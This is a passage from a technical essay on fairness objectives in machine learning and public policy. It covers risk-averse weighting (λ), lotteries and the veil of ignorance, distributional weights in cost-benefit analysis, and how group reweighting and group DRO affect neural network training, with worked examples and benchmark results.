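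A model's decisions can also change the people it is applied to, and so change the problem. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, study a lender that combines its own loss and a measure of unfairness in a weighted sum. The bank described earlier earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it loses 0.05 on average by lending to an applicant with a 79 per cent chance of repaying. On today's data, it can be fairer to her group only at its own expense. But if repaying would raise her chance next time to 90 per cent, her second loan would earn the bank 0.5 on average, and the bank could refuse her that loan if she defaulted on the first.

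Valdrighi and colleagues prove that in such cases, if unfairness means the loss of the worst-served group and the weight on fairness is small enough, some fairer policy is at least as good for both the lender and that group, and better for one of them, once each policy is judged on the population it produces. Credit-score data for white and Black Americans showed the same pattern when the lender counted only the loans it made. When it also counted wrongly refused applicants, some of its gain could come from borrowers whose defaults had made them easier to refuse correctly, which doesn't benefit them. Choosing ψ or λ doesn't prevent the planner from picking a policy that a fairer one would improve on, because both only select from the frontier she has drawn, which may be out of date.

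### An option that no fixed weights choose

The supporting-line argument fails when the frontier is not convex. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and everyone in a group has the same utility. The planner has only three policies, which give the groups utilities of (10, 2), (2, 10) and (5, 5). If the first group's weight is w and the second's is 1 − w, the policies score 2 + 8w, 10 − 8w and 5. The first two scores always add to 12, so at least one of them is 6 or more, which beats 5. No fixed weights therefore choose (5, 5), even though neither of the other policies is better for both groups.

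A planner who adds up the logarithms of the utilities chooses the equal policy, (5, 5). Adding logarithms ranks policies by the product of their utilities, and 5 × 5 = 25 is more than 10 × 2 = 20. If she adds square roots instead, (5, 5) scores 4.47 and the unequal policies score 4.58, so she chooses an unequal one. In the alpha-fairness family, she switches to the equal policy when α rises above about 0.65. If she applies Rigobon's exponential to these utilities, with their signs reversed to make them losses, she switches when λ rises above about 0.13.

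Risk aversion can thus reach policies that fixed weights can't, but only if it is strong enough. The Tchebycheff method, a non-linear alternative to weighted sums that Valdrighi and colleagues mention, can also reach them. It minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. If the ideal is (10, 10) and the weights are equal, the largest shortfalls for the three policies are 8, 8 and 5, so this method also picks (5, 5).

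### Equal chances or equal results

The planner could also toss a coin between (10, 2) and (2, 10), which gives each group an expected utility of 6. If she applies the logarithm to these expected utilities, the toss scores 2 × ln 6 = 3.58 and beats (5, 5), which scores 3.22. If she applies it to the utilities after the toss, the score is 3.00 whichever way the coin lands, so she prefers (5, 5). She then chooses (5, 5) even though both groups would rather have the toss.

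A planner with fixed weights has no reason to prefer the coin toss. If her weights are equal, the toss and the two unequal policies all score 6; otherwise, one of the unequal policies scores higher than the toss. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection to Harsanyi in 1967. Mongin and Pivato (2018) describe his example in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. A planner can give one unit of utility to A for certain, or toss a coin to decide whether A or B gets it. Total utility is 1 in every case, so Harsanyi's planner is indifferent, but Diamond thought the toss was better because it gave B a "fair shake".

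Many people share this intuition about scarce goods. In *Fairness and risk attitudes*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) discuss a case with one donated kidney and two patients who have equal claims to it. They point out that favouring a lottery conflicts with a widely accepted principle. However the lottery turns out, the result is no better than if the doctor had given the kidney to one of the patients without a lottery, so it is hard to see how holding one could be better. One answer, from the philosopher John Broome, is that the results do differ, since a patient who loses a fair lottery has at least been treated fairly. Another difficulty is that once the lottery has been held, the reasoning for holding it seems to recommend holding another.

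Harsanyi replied that Diamond had left out the most important lottery. Behind the veil of ignorance, a person has an even chance of being A or B. That person's chance of receiving the unit is one half whether A gets it for certain or the planner tosses a coin, so the toss adds nothing. Mongin and Pivato note a possible answer, that uncertainty about who one will be need not follow the same rules as uncertainty about what will happen to that person. Liang and Lu's two-stage lottery separates the two kinds of uncertainty, with risk aversion only in the first stage. If the coin toss belongs to the second stage, their chooser values it at 3.58 and agrees with Diamond.

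Two policies can rank in opposite orders depending on whether they are judged by equality of chances or equality of results. In an example by Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, which Mongin and Pivato repeat, one policy gives A 3 and B 1 for certain, while another tosses a coin to decide who gets 4 and who gets 0. The second policy gives both people the same chances, with an average of 2 each, but always leaves a gap of 4 between them, compared with 2 under the first. Adler and Sanchirico favour judging by results.

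The planner's ranking also depends on how the people affected feel about risk. Suppose the figures 10, 2 and 5 are thousands of dollars per person. The logarithmic planner considers (10, 2) as good as $4,470 for everyone. If people value the coin toss at a certain $4,800 and the planner respects their preferences, she ranks the toss above giving one group the larger sum outright, but below $5,000 for everyone. Bradley and Stefánsson prove that if people share the same attitude to risk, a planner who follows their unanimous preferences favours a lottery over an outright gift exactly when she is more averse to inequality than they are to risk.

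An algorithm can also toss a separate coin for each person. If the planner applies the first policy to a randomly chosen half of each group and the second policy to the rest, each group's actual average utility is 6, apart from small chance variations. Liang and colleagues let their algorithms randomise person by person in this way, which makes the set of achievable group errors convex. A planner who applies the logarithm to group averages then prefers randomising to (5, 5). But half the population still gets 10 and the other half 2, just as if she had favoured one group. A planner who applies the logarithm to individuals would still prefer 5 for everyone, because separate tosses don't reduce the number of people who get 2.

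## Choosing how risk-averse to be, and on whose behalf

A planner who relies on λ doesn't have to declare that one group counts for more than another, but she still has to choose λ. In the bank's problem, λ = 1.35 left each minority customer with a loss of 0.49 and λ = 4.9 left each with 0.36, and she couldn't tell from the bank's data which value was right. She has to judge how much a large loss matters compared with a small one. This is an advantage, because people who disagree about which group deserves extra weight might agree about that. But she can't interpret a value of λ until she has fixed the unit of loss, and it isn't obvious whose attitude to risk λ should represent.

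### λ and the unit of loss

Rigobon points out that multiplying every loss by the same number can change his ranking of models. Suppose the planner multiplies all losses by β. The objective becomes

(1/λ) log((1/n) Σ exp(λβℓ_i)) = β × (1/(βλ)) log((1/n) Σ exp(βλℓ_i)).

The right-hand side is β times the original objective with βλ in place of λ. The factor β in front doesn't affect which model scores lowest, so the planner chooses as if her risk aversion were βλ. If she measures loss in units one-tenth the size, λ = 1 has the same effect as λ = 10 in the original units.

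The table shows this for the earlier population in which half the people have a loss of 0.2 and half have 0.5.

| Unit | Losses | λ | Weight on the worse-served half | Equivalent certain loss, in the original unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 and 0.5 | 1 | 57% | 0.361 |
| Ten times finer | 2 and 5 | 1 | 95% | 0.436 |
| Ten times finer | 2 and 5 | 0.1 | 57% | 0.361 |

This mistake is easy to make. A programmer who records probabilities as percentages instead of fractions multiplies every squared error by 10,000. With λ = 1, a person whose loss is 0.001 higher than another's on the original scale then gets about 22,000 times the other person's weight, so a planner who meant to be mildly cautious is acting almost as a pure Rawlsian.

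One way to avoid confusion is to replace λ with the increase in loss that doubles a person's weight, which is easier to picture. This increase is (log 2)/λ, or about 0.69/λ. With λ = 5 it is 0.14, or 1.4 on the finer scale. A regulator who wanted several lenders to be equally risk-averse could specify the increase and its unit, provided the lenders measured loss in the same way.

The planner could also infer λ from a choice. If she considers a certain loss of 0.4 as bad as an even chance of 0.2 or 0.5, her λ is about 4.8. With that λ, she would also have to accept a certain loss of up to 0.86 to avoid an even chance of 0 or 1, which she may well find excessive. If so, no single λ describes her, and she needs either a different function or a λ that she uses only for losses of a certain size.

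### What the alternatives assume

The power objectives compared earlier avoid the problem. Applying the exponential to the logarithm of each loss gives exp(λ log ℓ) = ℓ^λ, so the planner minimises the average of ℓ^λ. A change of unit adds the same constant to every logarithm, which multiplies the average by a constant factor and leaves the planner's choice unchanged.

In return, the planner has to accept that the relative weights of two people depend only on the ratio of their losses. With an exponent of 3, someone whose loss is twice another's has four times the weight, whether the losses are 0.01 and 0.02 or 0.3 and 0.6. Under the exponential with λ = 5, the ratio of their weights is 1.05 in the first case and 4.5 in the second. A power function also needs the natural zero discussed earlier, which an overall level of wellbeing may lack.

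A planner might want her ranking not to depend on the unit or zero point used to measure utility. The economist Eric Maskin proved in 1978 that if she also treats everyone alike, never reverses her ranking abruptly because of tiny changes, and ignores people whom a choice doesn't affect, she must add up utilities with no risk aversion. Objectives based on rank, such as minimax and the average loss of the worst-served fraction, can include some risk aversion because they don't meet the last condition.

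For example, suppose the planner gives the worst-served of three people a weight of 3, the next a weight of 2 and the best-served a weight of 1. She can change Ben's and Cara's losses from 0.1 and 0.5 to 0.35 each. If Ana has no loss, Cara counts 1.5 times as much as Ben, which is not enough to justify the change, because Ben's loss rises by 0.25 and Cara's falls by only 0.15. If Ana has a loss of 1, Cara counts twice as much as Ben and the planner makes the change, even though Ana's loss is the same under both options. Rigobon's exponential avoids this dependence on people whom the decision doesn't affect, which is a reason to accept its sensitivity to units.

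### Following the people affected

Rigobon suggests that the planner could choose a model according to the risk appetite of the people it affects. He expects them to be less risk-averse about low-stakes decisions and to favour something closer to the Rawlsian objective in credit and criminal justice. He therefore sees no reason to expect one level of fairness to suit every use.

If losses measure harm, however, a constant λ already has this effect. Suppose a music service and a court both score their models by squared errors between 0 and 1, and a completely wrong prediction does 1 unit of harm to a listener and 1,000 to a defendant. A planner with λ = 0.01 per unit of harm would use λ = 0.01 on the music service's errors and λ = 10 on the court's, with the same attitude to risk in both cases. If she measured harm correctly and also raised λ for the court, she would count the stakes twice.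 Rigobon's advice makes most sense for losses that measure prediction error, because they don't reflect the stakes.

The people affected also differ in how risk-averse they are. Suppose half of them have λ = 1 and half have λ = 10. Averaging their λs gives 5.5. But if the planner asks each person what certain loss would be as bad as an even chance of losing 0.2 or 0.5, the answers are 0.361 and 0.436, and their average corresponds to a λ of about 4.6. She must also decide whether to ask savers as well as borrowers, and possible victims as well as defendants. And if the people whom a model serves worst tolerate risk well, basing λ on their preferences gives them less protection, although their losses are no smaller than anyone else's.

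Rawls would have rejected setting λ by survey, because it makes the protection of people who are badly served depend on attitudes to risk. His veil hides even the parties' own inclination to take or avoid chances, because he did not want principles of justice to depend on it. As the section on the veil explained, he argued for caution from the circumstances of the choice rather than from the chooser's temperament.

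### Risk to oneself and inequality between others

Suppose a woman stakes $1,000 of her own money on an even chance of getting back $2,200 or nothing. Her average gain is $100, and if she loses, she at least had an equal chance of winning. Now suppose an official takes $1,000 from one person and gives $1,200 to another. The average gain per person is also $100, but the person who lost money never had a chance to win. Someone could take the bet and still refuse to make the transfer. Conversely, a very risk-averse person might buy every kind of insurance and not care about inequality between strangers.

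Rawls made a similar complaint about utilitarianism, which he thought treated a whole society as if it were one person balancing gains against losses. The veil is supposed to connect the two cases by having the chooser imagine that she could be either person. Anyone who thinks an imaginary chance doesn't compensate for a real loss will reject that connection and want λ to express concern about inequality rather than aversion to risk.

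Harsanyi accepted the connection but saw no need for λ. In *Nonlinear Social Welfare Functions* (1975), he argued against applying a further concave function to people's utilities. An extra dollar usually does less for a rich person than for a poor one, so a utilitarian favours giving it to the poor person. But in his view, utility itself does not become less valuable as a person gets more of it. Applying λ to his utilities would also count people's dislike of risk twice, as explained earlier.

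For instance, let each person's utility be the square root of income in thousands of dollars. The first policy gives two people $100,000 each, so both have a utility of 10. The second gives one person $36,000 and the other $225,000, for utilities of 6 and 15. If they had to choose before knowing who would get which income, both would choose the second policy, because its average utility is 10.5. If the planner applies Rigobon's exponential to these utilities, with their signs reversed, she rejects the second policy for any λ above about 0.05. Harsanyi would say she has overruled a gamble that both people wanted to take. She could reply that once the policy is in force, one person has $36,000 and the other has $225,000, and neither is facing a gamble.

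Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected to a different step in Harsanyi's argument. His method assigns numbers to outcomes so that a person's choices between gambles maximise the expected value of those numbers. The numbers describe the person's choices, but the method does not show that they measure wellbeing. If the square root reflects the person's caution, and wellbeing rises in proportion to income, then adding up square roots gives extra weight to people with less wellbeing, which a utilitarian sum would not do.

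The philosopher Hilary Greaves replied in 2017 that the objection assumes wellbeing has a precise scale of its own, which the numbers derived from gambles might or might not match. She argued that everyday talk of wellbeing leaves the scale open, so Harsanyi was free to define it through choices under risk. Her argument defends his use of the word "utilitarian" but gives no guidance on how a planner who has some other measure of harm should use it.

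This dispute matters for λ because Rigobon describes loss in two ways. He first assumes that loss is the disutility a person suffers. Later, in the veil argument, he supposes that a loss of ℓ carries a disutility proportional to exp(λℓ), and notes that his objective is then utilitarian in that disutility. On the first reading, losses already measure harm in full, and λ expresses how much more the planner cares about harm to people who are badly off, which no study of how people experience losses could settle. On the second, λ is how quickly harm grows as losses get larger. Researchers could try to measure that, and the planner's value judgement would be that everyone's harm counts equally.

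### Experiments that separate the two attitudes

Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman (2005), in *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?*, tried to measure risk aversion and inequality aversion separately. They asked people to choose between imagined societies on behalf of a grandchild. In the risk part, the grandchild's income was uncertain, so a respondent who disliked risk would accept a lower average income for a narrower range. In the inequality part, respondents knew what the grandchild would earn, and the societies differed in how equal they were. Because that income was certain, respondents who gave up some of it for more equality were not insuring the grandchild against a low income.

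The median coefficient of relative risk aversion was between 2 and 3. A person with a coefficient of 2 values an even chance of $20,000 or $30,000 at $24,000, and a person with a coefficient of 3 values it at about $23,500. Women and left-wing voters were more averse than others to both risk and inequality, so the two attitudes tend to go together. But respondents were willing to pay for equality even when the grandchild's income was certain and there was no personal risk. Part of that willingness may still be self-interest, since a more equal society might have less crime.

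The value of λ that these coefficients imply depends on income. For small risks, λ is roughly the coefficient divided by income, so a coefficient of 2.5 gives a λ of 0.0001 per dollar for someone with an income of $25,000 and 0.00001 per dollar for someone with an income of $250,000.

Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice*, studied a choice closer to the planner's. In five studies, 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group harvest trees. Some members had fields with many trees and others had few. Under one principle, the assistant would maximise the group's total harvest, which meant helping mostly in the richer fields. Under the other, it would give priority to the worst-off. Only some participants knew their own position when they chose.

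Participants behind the veil chose to help the worst-off more often than those who knew their positions. Neither risk attitudes nor political preferences adequately explained the choices. Participants behind the veil also more often cited fairness, unprompted, as a reason for their decisions. When they later learned their positions and could choose again, they were more likely to keep their original principle, even if changing it would have benefited them.

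This supports the veil as a way of choosing an objective, but it weakens Rigobon's account of what λ measures. If people behind the veil want to help the worst-off because they think it fair, a planner who infers λ from their private gambles will probably set it too low. The studies can't provide a better value for λ, because participants chose between two principles rather than along a scale. Participants were also playing a game, and people might choose differently if the algorithm decided who got a mortgage.

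### Asking participants for the objective

If concern about inequality is a separate attitude, the planner could ask people about it directly. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (2024), work out what would happen if she did. In their model, a designer divides goods among people who report how much they value each good and also how much they dislike inequality. Person i's overall value is

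v_i = u_i − α_i × (average shortfall behind others) − β_i × (average lead over others),

where u_i is the utility of the goods that person receives. People dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead, and both coefficients are below one half. (This α is unrelated to the exponent in alpha-fairness.) The usual designer maximises the sum of the u_i, and the participatory designer maximises the sum of the v_i.

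For example, one person would get 10 units of utility from all of a divisible good, and another would get 6. The usual designer gives it all to the first person. The participatory designer maximizes total utility minus s times the gap between the two people's utilities, where s is the first person's β plus the second person's α. If s is below 0.25, she makes the same choice as the usual designer. If s is above 0.25, she gives the first person three-eighths of the good and the second person the rest, so each gets 3.75 units of utility and the total falls from 10 to 7.5.

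Shirali and colleagues prove that the loss in total utility grows at most in proportion to people's aversion to inequality, however many people there are. In the example, the designer gives up total utility only if s times the reduction in the gap is at least as large as the loss. The gap is at most 10, so with s = 0.25 she can lose at most 2.5. With more people, each person's shortfall or lead is an average over all the others, so the penalty doesn't grow with the population. When people's valuations of the goods are independent draws from the same distribution, the bound is tighter and rises only with the square of the aversion.

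The gain by the participants' own standards can be many times the loss, but a single person can lose a lot. In the example, the first person's utility falls by 62.5 per cent. Shirali and colleagues find that the ratio of a person's old utility to their new utility can grow in proportion to the number of participants.

People also have a reason to exaggerate their aversion to inequality. If the first person's β and the second person's α are both 0.1, the second person gets nothing. If the second person claims an α of 0.2 instead, s rises to 0.3 and that person receives 3.75 units. Shirali and colleagues discuss designs that might get people to answer honestly. Their results are theoretical and don't establish how inequality-averse real participants would be.

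Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, makes a broader case for using people's actual preferences. He worries that economists often adopt welfare functions remote from what the population wants, and sometimes pick ones that justify policies they already favour. He proposes welfare functions that reflect people's varied views about equality as well as about their own lives. But he acknowledges that some people want to increase inequalities in directions they favour, or to discriminate against particular groups. A planner must either count these preferences too or exclude them, which means again deciding for herself what fairness requires.

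### One elasticity for a whole government

Governments have already tried to derive weights from a single number. Cost–benefit analysis adds up what people would pay for a policy's benefits, or to avoid its costs. Because a dollar usually matters more to a poor person, some official guidance has let analysts weight these amounts by

(income / reference income)^(−ε),

where ε is the *elasticity of marginal utility*, which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) describes the American version, which compares a subgroup's median income with the national median.

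The White House budget office adopted this formula, with ε = 1.4, in its November 2023 revision of Circular A-4, its guide to analysing regulations. Hemel (2024), in *Wealth, Schmealth, Welfare, and Schmelfare*, notes that the circular encouraged but did not require agencies to use the weights. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) reports that the Trump administration withdrew the revision in 2025.

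The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraising policies, used an elasticity of 1.3. Batley (2026) sets out the formula in *Distribution Incidence Research*, a report for the Department for Transport, and remarks that governments around the world rarely use such weights. The Treasury issued a new edition in February 2026, and Webster (2026) writes in *The Green Book 2026* that it keeps the analytical foundations of earlier ones. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), published the same month, sets the elasticity at 1.0 for comparing benefits at different dates and lists published estimates of 1.3 and, from Groom and Maddison, 1.5.

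| ε | Where it comes from | Weight at half the reference income | Weight at twice the reference income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | UK discounting guidance, February 2026 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 1.3 | UK Green Book, 2022 edition | 2.46 | 0.41 |
| 1.4 | US Circular A-4, 2023 to 2025 | 2.64 | 0.38 |
| 1.5 | Groom and Maddison's estimate | 2.83 | 0.35 |

With a reference income of $44,000 and ε = 1.4, a household with an income of $22,000 has a weight of (22,000/44,000)^(−1.4) = 2^1.4 = 2.64, so a $100 benefit to this household counts as $264. The formula uses a ratio of incomes, so the weight would be the same in dollars or cents. The coefficients of 2 to 3 that Carlsson and colleagues found would give the household a weight of 4 to 8.

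The same elasticity affects how much weight future people receive. The British discount rate of 3.5 per cent consists of 1.5 per cent for impatience and the risk of catastrophe, plus the elasticity times expected growth of 2 per cent. Raising the elasticity from 1.0 to 1.3 would raise the rate to 4.1 per cent and cut the present value of £1,000 in thirty years from £356 to £300. To be consistent, analysts who give more weight to the poor today would give less to future people, whom they expect to be richer.

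Weighting can turn a policy's net benefit into a net cost. Equitable Growth describes an analysis of a proposed US rule on testing talc products for asbestos. Weighting multiplied the benefits to consumers by 1.397 and their costs by 1.957, because the costs fell more heavily on poorer households. If the benefits were $10 million and the costs $9 million, weighting would turn a gain of $1 million into a loss of $3.6 million. Weighting made little difference for a rule on heat at work, where it raised the ratio of benefits to costs from 1.18 to 1.29.

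Using the formula still involves arbitrary choices. Without a limit, a household with $7,000 would have a weight of about 13. Equitable Growth therefore recommends limits that it describes as arbitrary, with a maximum weight of 5, which applies to households below about $14,000, and a minimum of 0.2, which applies to those above about $140,000.

In principle, these weights contain no aversion to inequality beyond the effect of income on utility. Batley explains that analysts normally count everyone's utility equally and correct only for the fact that an extra pound is worth more to some people than to others. They are therefore utilitarians with λ = 0. But the same weights could also be described with a positive λ. If utility is the logarithm of income and the planner applies Rigobon's exponential to it, with the sign reversed, an extra dollar has a weight proportional to income^(−(1 + λ)).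 An elasticity of 1.4 could therefore mean that the value of money falls quickly as income rises and λ is zero, or that it falls more slowly and λ is 0.4. The implied weights in Mexico's PROGRESA programme were ambiguous in a similar way.

Hammitt (2026) argues in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* that every method of estimating how income affects wellbeing relies on strong assumptions, because nobody has an objective way to compare wellbeing between people. He concludes that analysts have to choose the weights by judgement. The GW Regulatory Studies Center had objected to the draft American guidance on these grounds, saying that precise-looking weights would make policymakers think they were making a scientific decision when "the value judgment is buried in the numbers". An official could answer much of that objection by publishing ε and the results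 under several values of it, and a planner could do the same with λ.

Hemel objects that the 2023 method counted the gain from redistribution but not the harm to incentives. If a regulation's benefits shrink as people earn more, they have less incentive to earn. He also asks whether an agency should redistribute at all, since Congress can do so through taxes and may undo what the agency has done. A bank or hospital that chooses its own λ has a weaker claim than an agency to make such decisions for the public.

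### Weights by income, not by race or sex

Under the cost–benefit formula, two households of the same size and income have the same weight, whatever their race or sex. Equitable Growth says that weighting by race, ethnicity or disability would be very different in both concept and method, and Hemel also treats it as a separate approach. Like λ, the formula cannot express a claim based on past exclusion.

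An analyst also can't safely convert a group's average income into a group weight. Suppose half of a group's households have $22,000 and half have $88,000. Their weights are 2.64 and 0.38, which average 1.51. But the group's average income is $55,000, and the weight at that income is 0.73. An analyst who used 0.73 would give the group less weight than the reference household, even though its members' average weight is higher than the reference household's.

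Job titles can mislead in the same way. Equitable Growth's analyst expected teachers in Head Start, the American preschool programme for poor children, to have a weight well above 1 because they earn little. Their weight was 0.713, since many of them live with people who earn much more. Group differences do sometimes affect the weights through household size. Hispanic Americans live in households with 0.85 more members on average than other Americans, so the same household income supports more people, and adjusting for this raises their weight.

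## What the weights do in training

The choice of ψ or λ matters only if it changes the model the planner ends up with. It did in the bank's problem, because no setting of θ suited both groups. A large neural network can often fit all its training records almost perfectly, and then neither kind of weight has much effect.

### Networks that fit every record

If a model has zero loss on every training record, the weighted total is also zero, so the model is optimal for every ψ and every λ. *Overparameterised* networks, which have more adjustable numbers than training records, can usually get very close to zero loss. But many different models fit the records equally well and make different predictions for new people. The weights could still matter if they determined which of these models training produces.

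In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested this by training a network to tell cats from dogs. They used 5,000 photographs of each and varied the weight on one class from 1/256 to 256 times the weight on the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many new images the network classified as dogs. The effect faded with each *epoch*, or pass through the data, and after 1,000 epochs the weights had no clear relation to the classifications. A language model that judged whether two sentences meant the same thing behaved similarly, but the effect took more than 100 epochs to settle. Developers usually train that model for only three or four epochs, so weights may matter more in ordinary use than after long training.

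A small example helps to explain the result. A model predicts an outcome from three characteristics, with one coefficient for each, and the coefficients start at zero. One training record has characteristics (1, 0, 1) and outcome 1, and the other has characteristics (0, 1, 1) and outcome 2. With squared error, each training step adds some multiple of (1, 0, 1) and some multiple of (0, 1, 1) to the coefficients. The weights change the size of these multiples but can't move the coefficients in any other direction, so they always have the form (a, b, a + b). Fitting both records requires

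2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 2,

and the only solution is a = 0, b = 1. Training therefore ends at (0, 1, 1), even if the planner counts one record a hundred times as much as the other. The coefficients (1, 2, 0) would also fit both records, but training can't reach them from zero.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove this for linear models and show that very wide neural networks come close to it. Their proof also covers weights that change during training, as long as each settles at a positive value. The exponential weights do so here because they become equal as the losses approach zero, at which point the planner's risk aversion no longer affects them.

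Classification works slightly differently, because a model can keep reducing its loss by becoming more confident. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, study linear models that can separate the two classes completely. The boundary between the classes moves towards the position with the widest gap to the nearest records on either side, and the weights affect only how quickly it gets there. If the classes can't be separated completely, the weights also affect where the boundary ends up.

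When a bank predicts default from five characteristics, many applicants will look alike, but some will repay and others won't. No model can fit them all, so ψ affects the coefficients, as it did in the common predictor for two groups. A network with thousands of inputs may be able to tell every past applicant apart.

### Restoring the effect

A planner who uses such a network can make the weights matter by preventing a perfect fit, which is called *regularisation*. An *L2 penalty* adds a term to the training loss that grows with the size of the coefficients, and *early stopping* ends training before the network has fitted all the training data. Byrd and Lipton found that the weights had some effect with either technique, but that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore their effect.

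The strength of the penalty then helps determine how much ψ matters. If a planner chose ψ = 1.5 after long public consultation, an engineer who halved the penalty to improve accuracy could unknowingly undo much of the effect of that choice.

A penalty lets the group weights make a real difference only if it is strong enough that the network fits its training records noticeably worse. Zhai and colleagues prove that if a wide network still reaches a training loss below ε under the penalty, its predictions differ from those of unweighted training by at most an amount proportional to √ε. The theory assumes very wide networks and long training, so it is only a rough guide to the networks that firms use.

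Deleting records works differently from weighting them, because it changes what the network has to fit. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the network assigned more new images to the other class. Weighting the remaining records to compensate did not reverse this shift.

### Raising the weight of the worst-served group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a widely used way to train a network for the minimax objective over groups. The method is *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO. It needs the group of every training record, though not of the people the model later serves. The training loop has these steps:

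1. Give every group the same weight q.
2. Pick a group at random and draw one of its records.
3. Compute the model's loss on that record, and multiply the group's q by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
5. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on that record, making the adjustment proportional to the group's q.
6. Return to step 2.

A group with high losses gains weight each time the loop draws it. Suppose two groups have losses of 0.5 and 0.2, and η is 0.1. Drawing each group once increases the ratio of their weights by a factor of exp(0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 1.03. If the losses stay the same, the ratio is 4.5 after 50 draws from each group and 20 after 100. Rigobon's exponential with λ = 5 also gives a ratio of 4.5 for these losses, but that ratio stays at 4.5. The loop's ratio keeps growing as long as the gap lasts, so the loop approaches the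 minimax objective rather than a compromise. The extra calculations add less than 5 per cent to the training time.

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three datasets in which a clue works for most examples but misleads on the rest. In Waterbirds, the task is to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually matches the type of bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. The table shows the percentage of new examples classified correctly in the worst-served group.

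| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, trained until it fits | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, trained until it fits | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Plain, stopped early | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

When training continued until the network fit the training data, both plain training and group DRO classified at least 99 per cent of the training examples correctly in every group. Group DRO's reweighting loop therefore had almost no losses to respond to, and on two of the datasets it had almost no benefit. When training stopped early, the network still made mistakes. Plain training concentrated them in one small group, while group DRO spread them more evenly and lowered average accuracy by only one to three percentage points.

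A network can also do well on a small group in training and badly afterwards, because it has memorised the group's few members. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training records in the group and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the largest group, which has 3,498 images. Combined with a strong L2 penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7. Doubling C made the network do better on the small groups and worse on the large ones.

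### Fixed and adaptive weights compared

One alternative is to fix the weights so that every group counts equally. In Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, fixed weights came within about three points of group DRO on Waterbirds and within six on CelebA. On MultiNLI, they did slightly worse than plain training.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) ran a broader comparison in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They added CivilComments, a set of online comments that a model classifies as toxic or not, and tried 50 combinations of training settings for each method. Their balanced sampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest before training. The figures are again percentages for the worst-served group.

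| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Fixed weights, groups equal | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Balanced sampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the best average, but its whole advantage comes from MultiNLI. Over the other three datasets, it and fixed weights both average 81.3, and balanced sampling averages 82.2. Plain training also does far better in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments than in Sagawa and colleagues', perhaps because Idrissi and colleagues searched over more settings. Part of the apparent benefit of weighting may therefore come from careful tuning.

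Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is different because the misleading words appear in only a small share of the sentences, which would make balancing the groups too drastic. The smallest of the six groups has 1,521 examples, so balanced sampling keeps 9,126 of 206,175 examples, or about 4 per cent. Group DRO can put extra weight on a group without discarding the rest of the data.

They also measured worst-group accuracy with little regularisation. It fell by 12 points with fixed weights, 10 with group DRO and only 1.5 with balanced sampling. This fits the theory, since fitting all the training data removes the effect of weights but not of deletions. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives another reason deletion can help. If groups contain some very unusual members, a larger group will have more of them, and they strongly influence where the boundary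 ends up. Cutting the groups to equal size removes the larger group's advantage.

Group labels mattered most after training, when the developer chose among the trained models. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy, the four methods in the table lost 10 to 17 points for the worst-served group. A planner whose training objective needs no labels may therefore still want them for a sample of people, to check which model serves the groups best.

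### Hospital patients

Learning to ignore one clue in these datasets helps the minority a great deal. Real decisions about people may offer no such easy gain. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, used the records of 212,140 patients from one hospital database and about 52,000 from two intensive care databases. They grouped patients by age, sex, and race or ethnicity, and trained models to predict death in hospital, long stays and readmission.

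One study compared plain training on all patients with separate models for each group, balanced sampling, several versions of group DRO, and choosing the model that did best for its worst-served group. With few exceptions, none of the alternatives beat plain training for any group. Balanced sampling made the predicted risks of death more accurate on average for Black patients but did not improve the model's ability to rank them by risk. Group DRO over age groups made predictions worse, particularly for younger patients.

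### Training without group labels

Group DRO is no use to a planner who doesn't know people's groups. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, developed a version that uses only individual losses. For a given threshold ρ, it minimises the average of

max(ℓ − ρ, 0)²,

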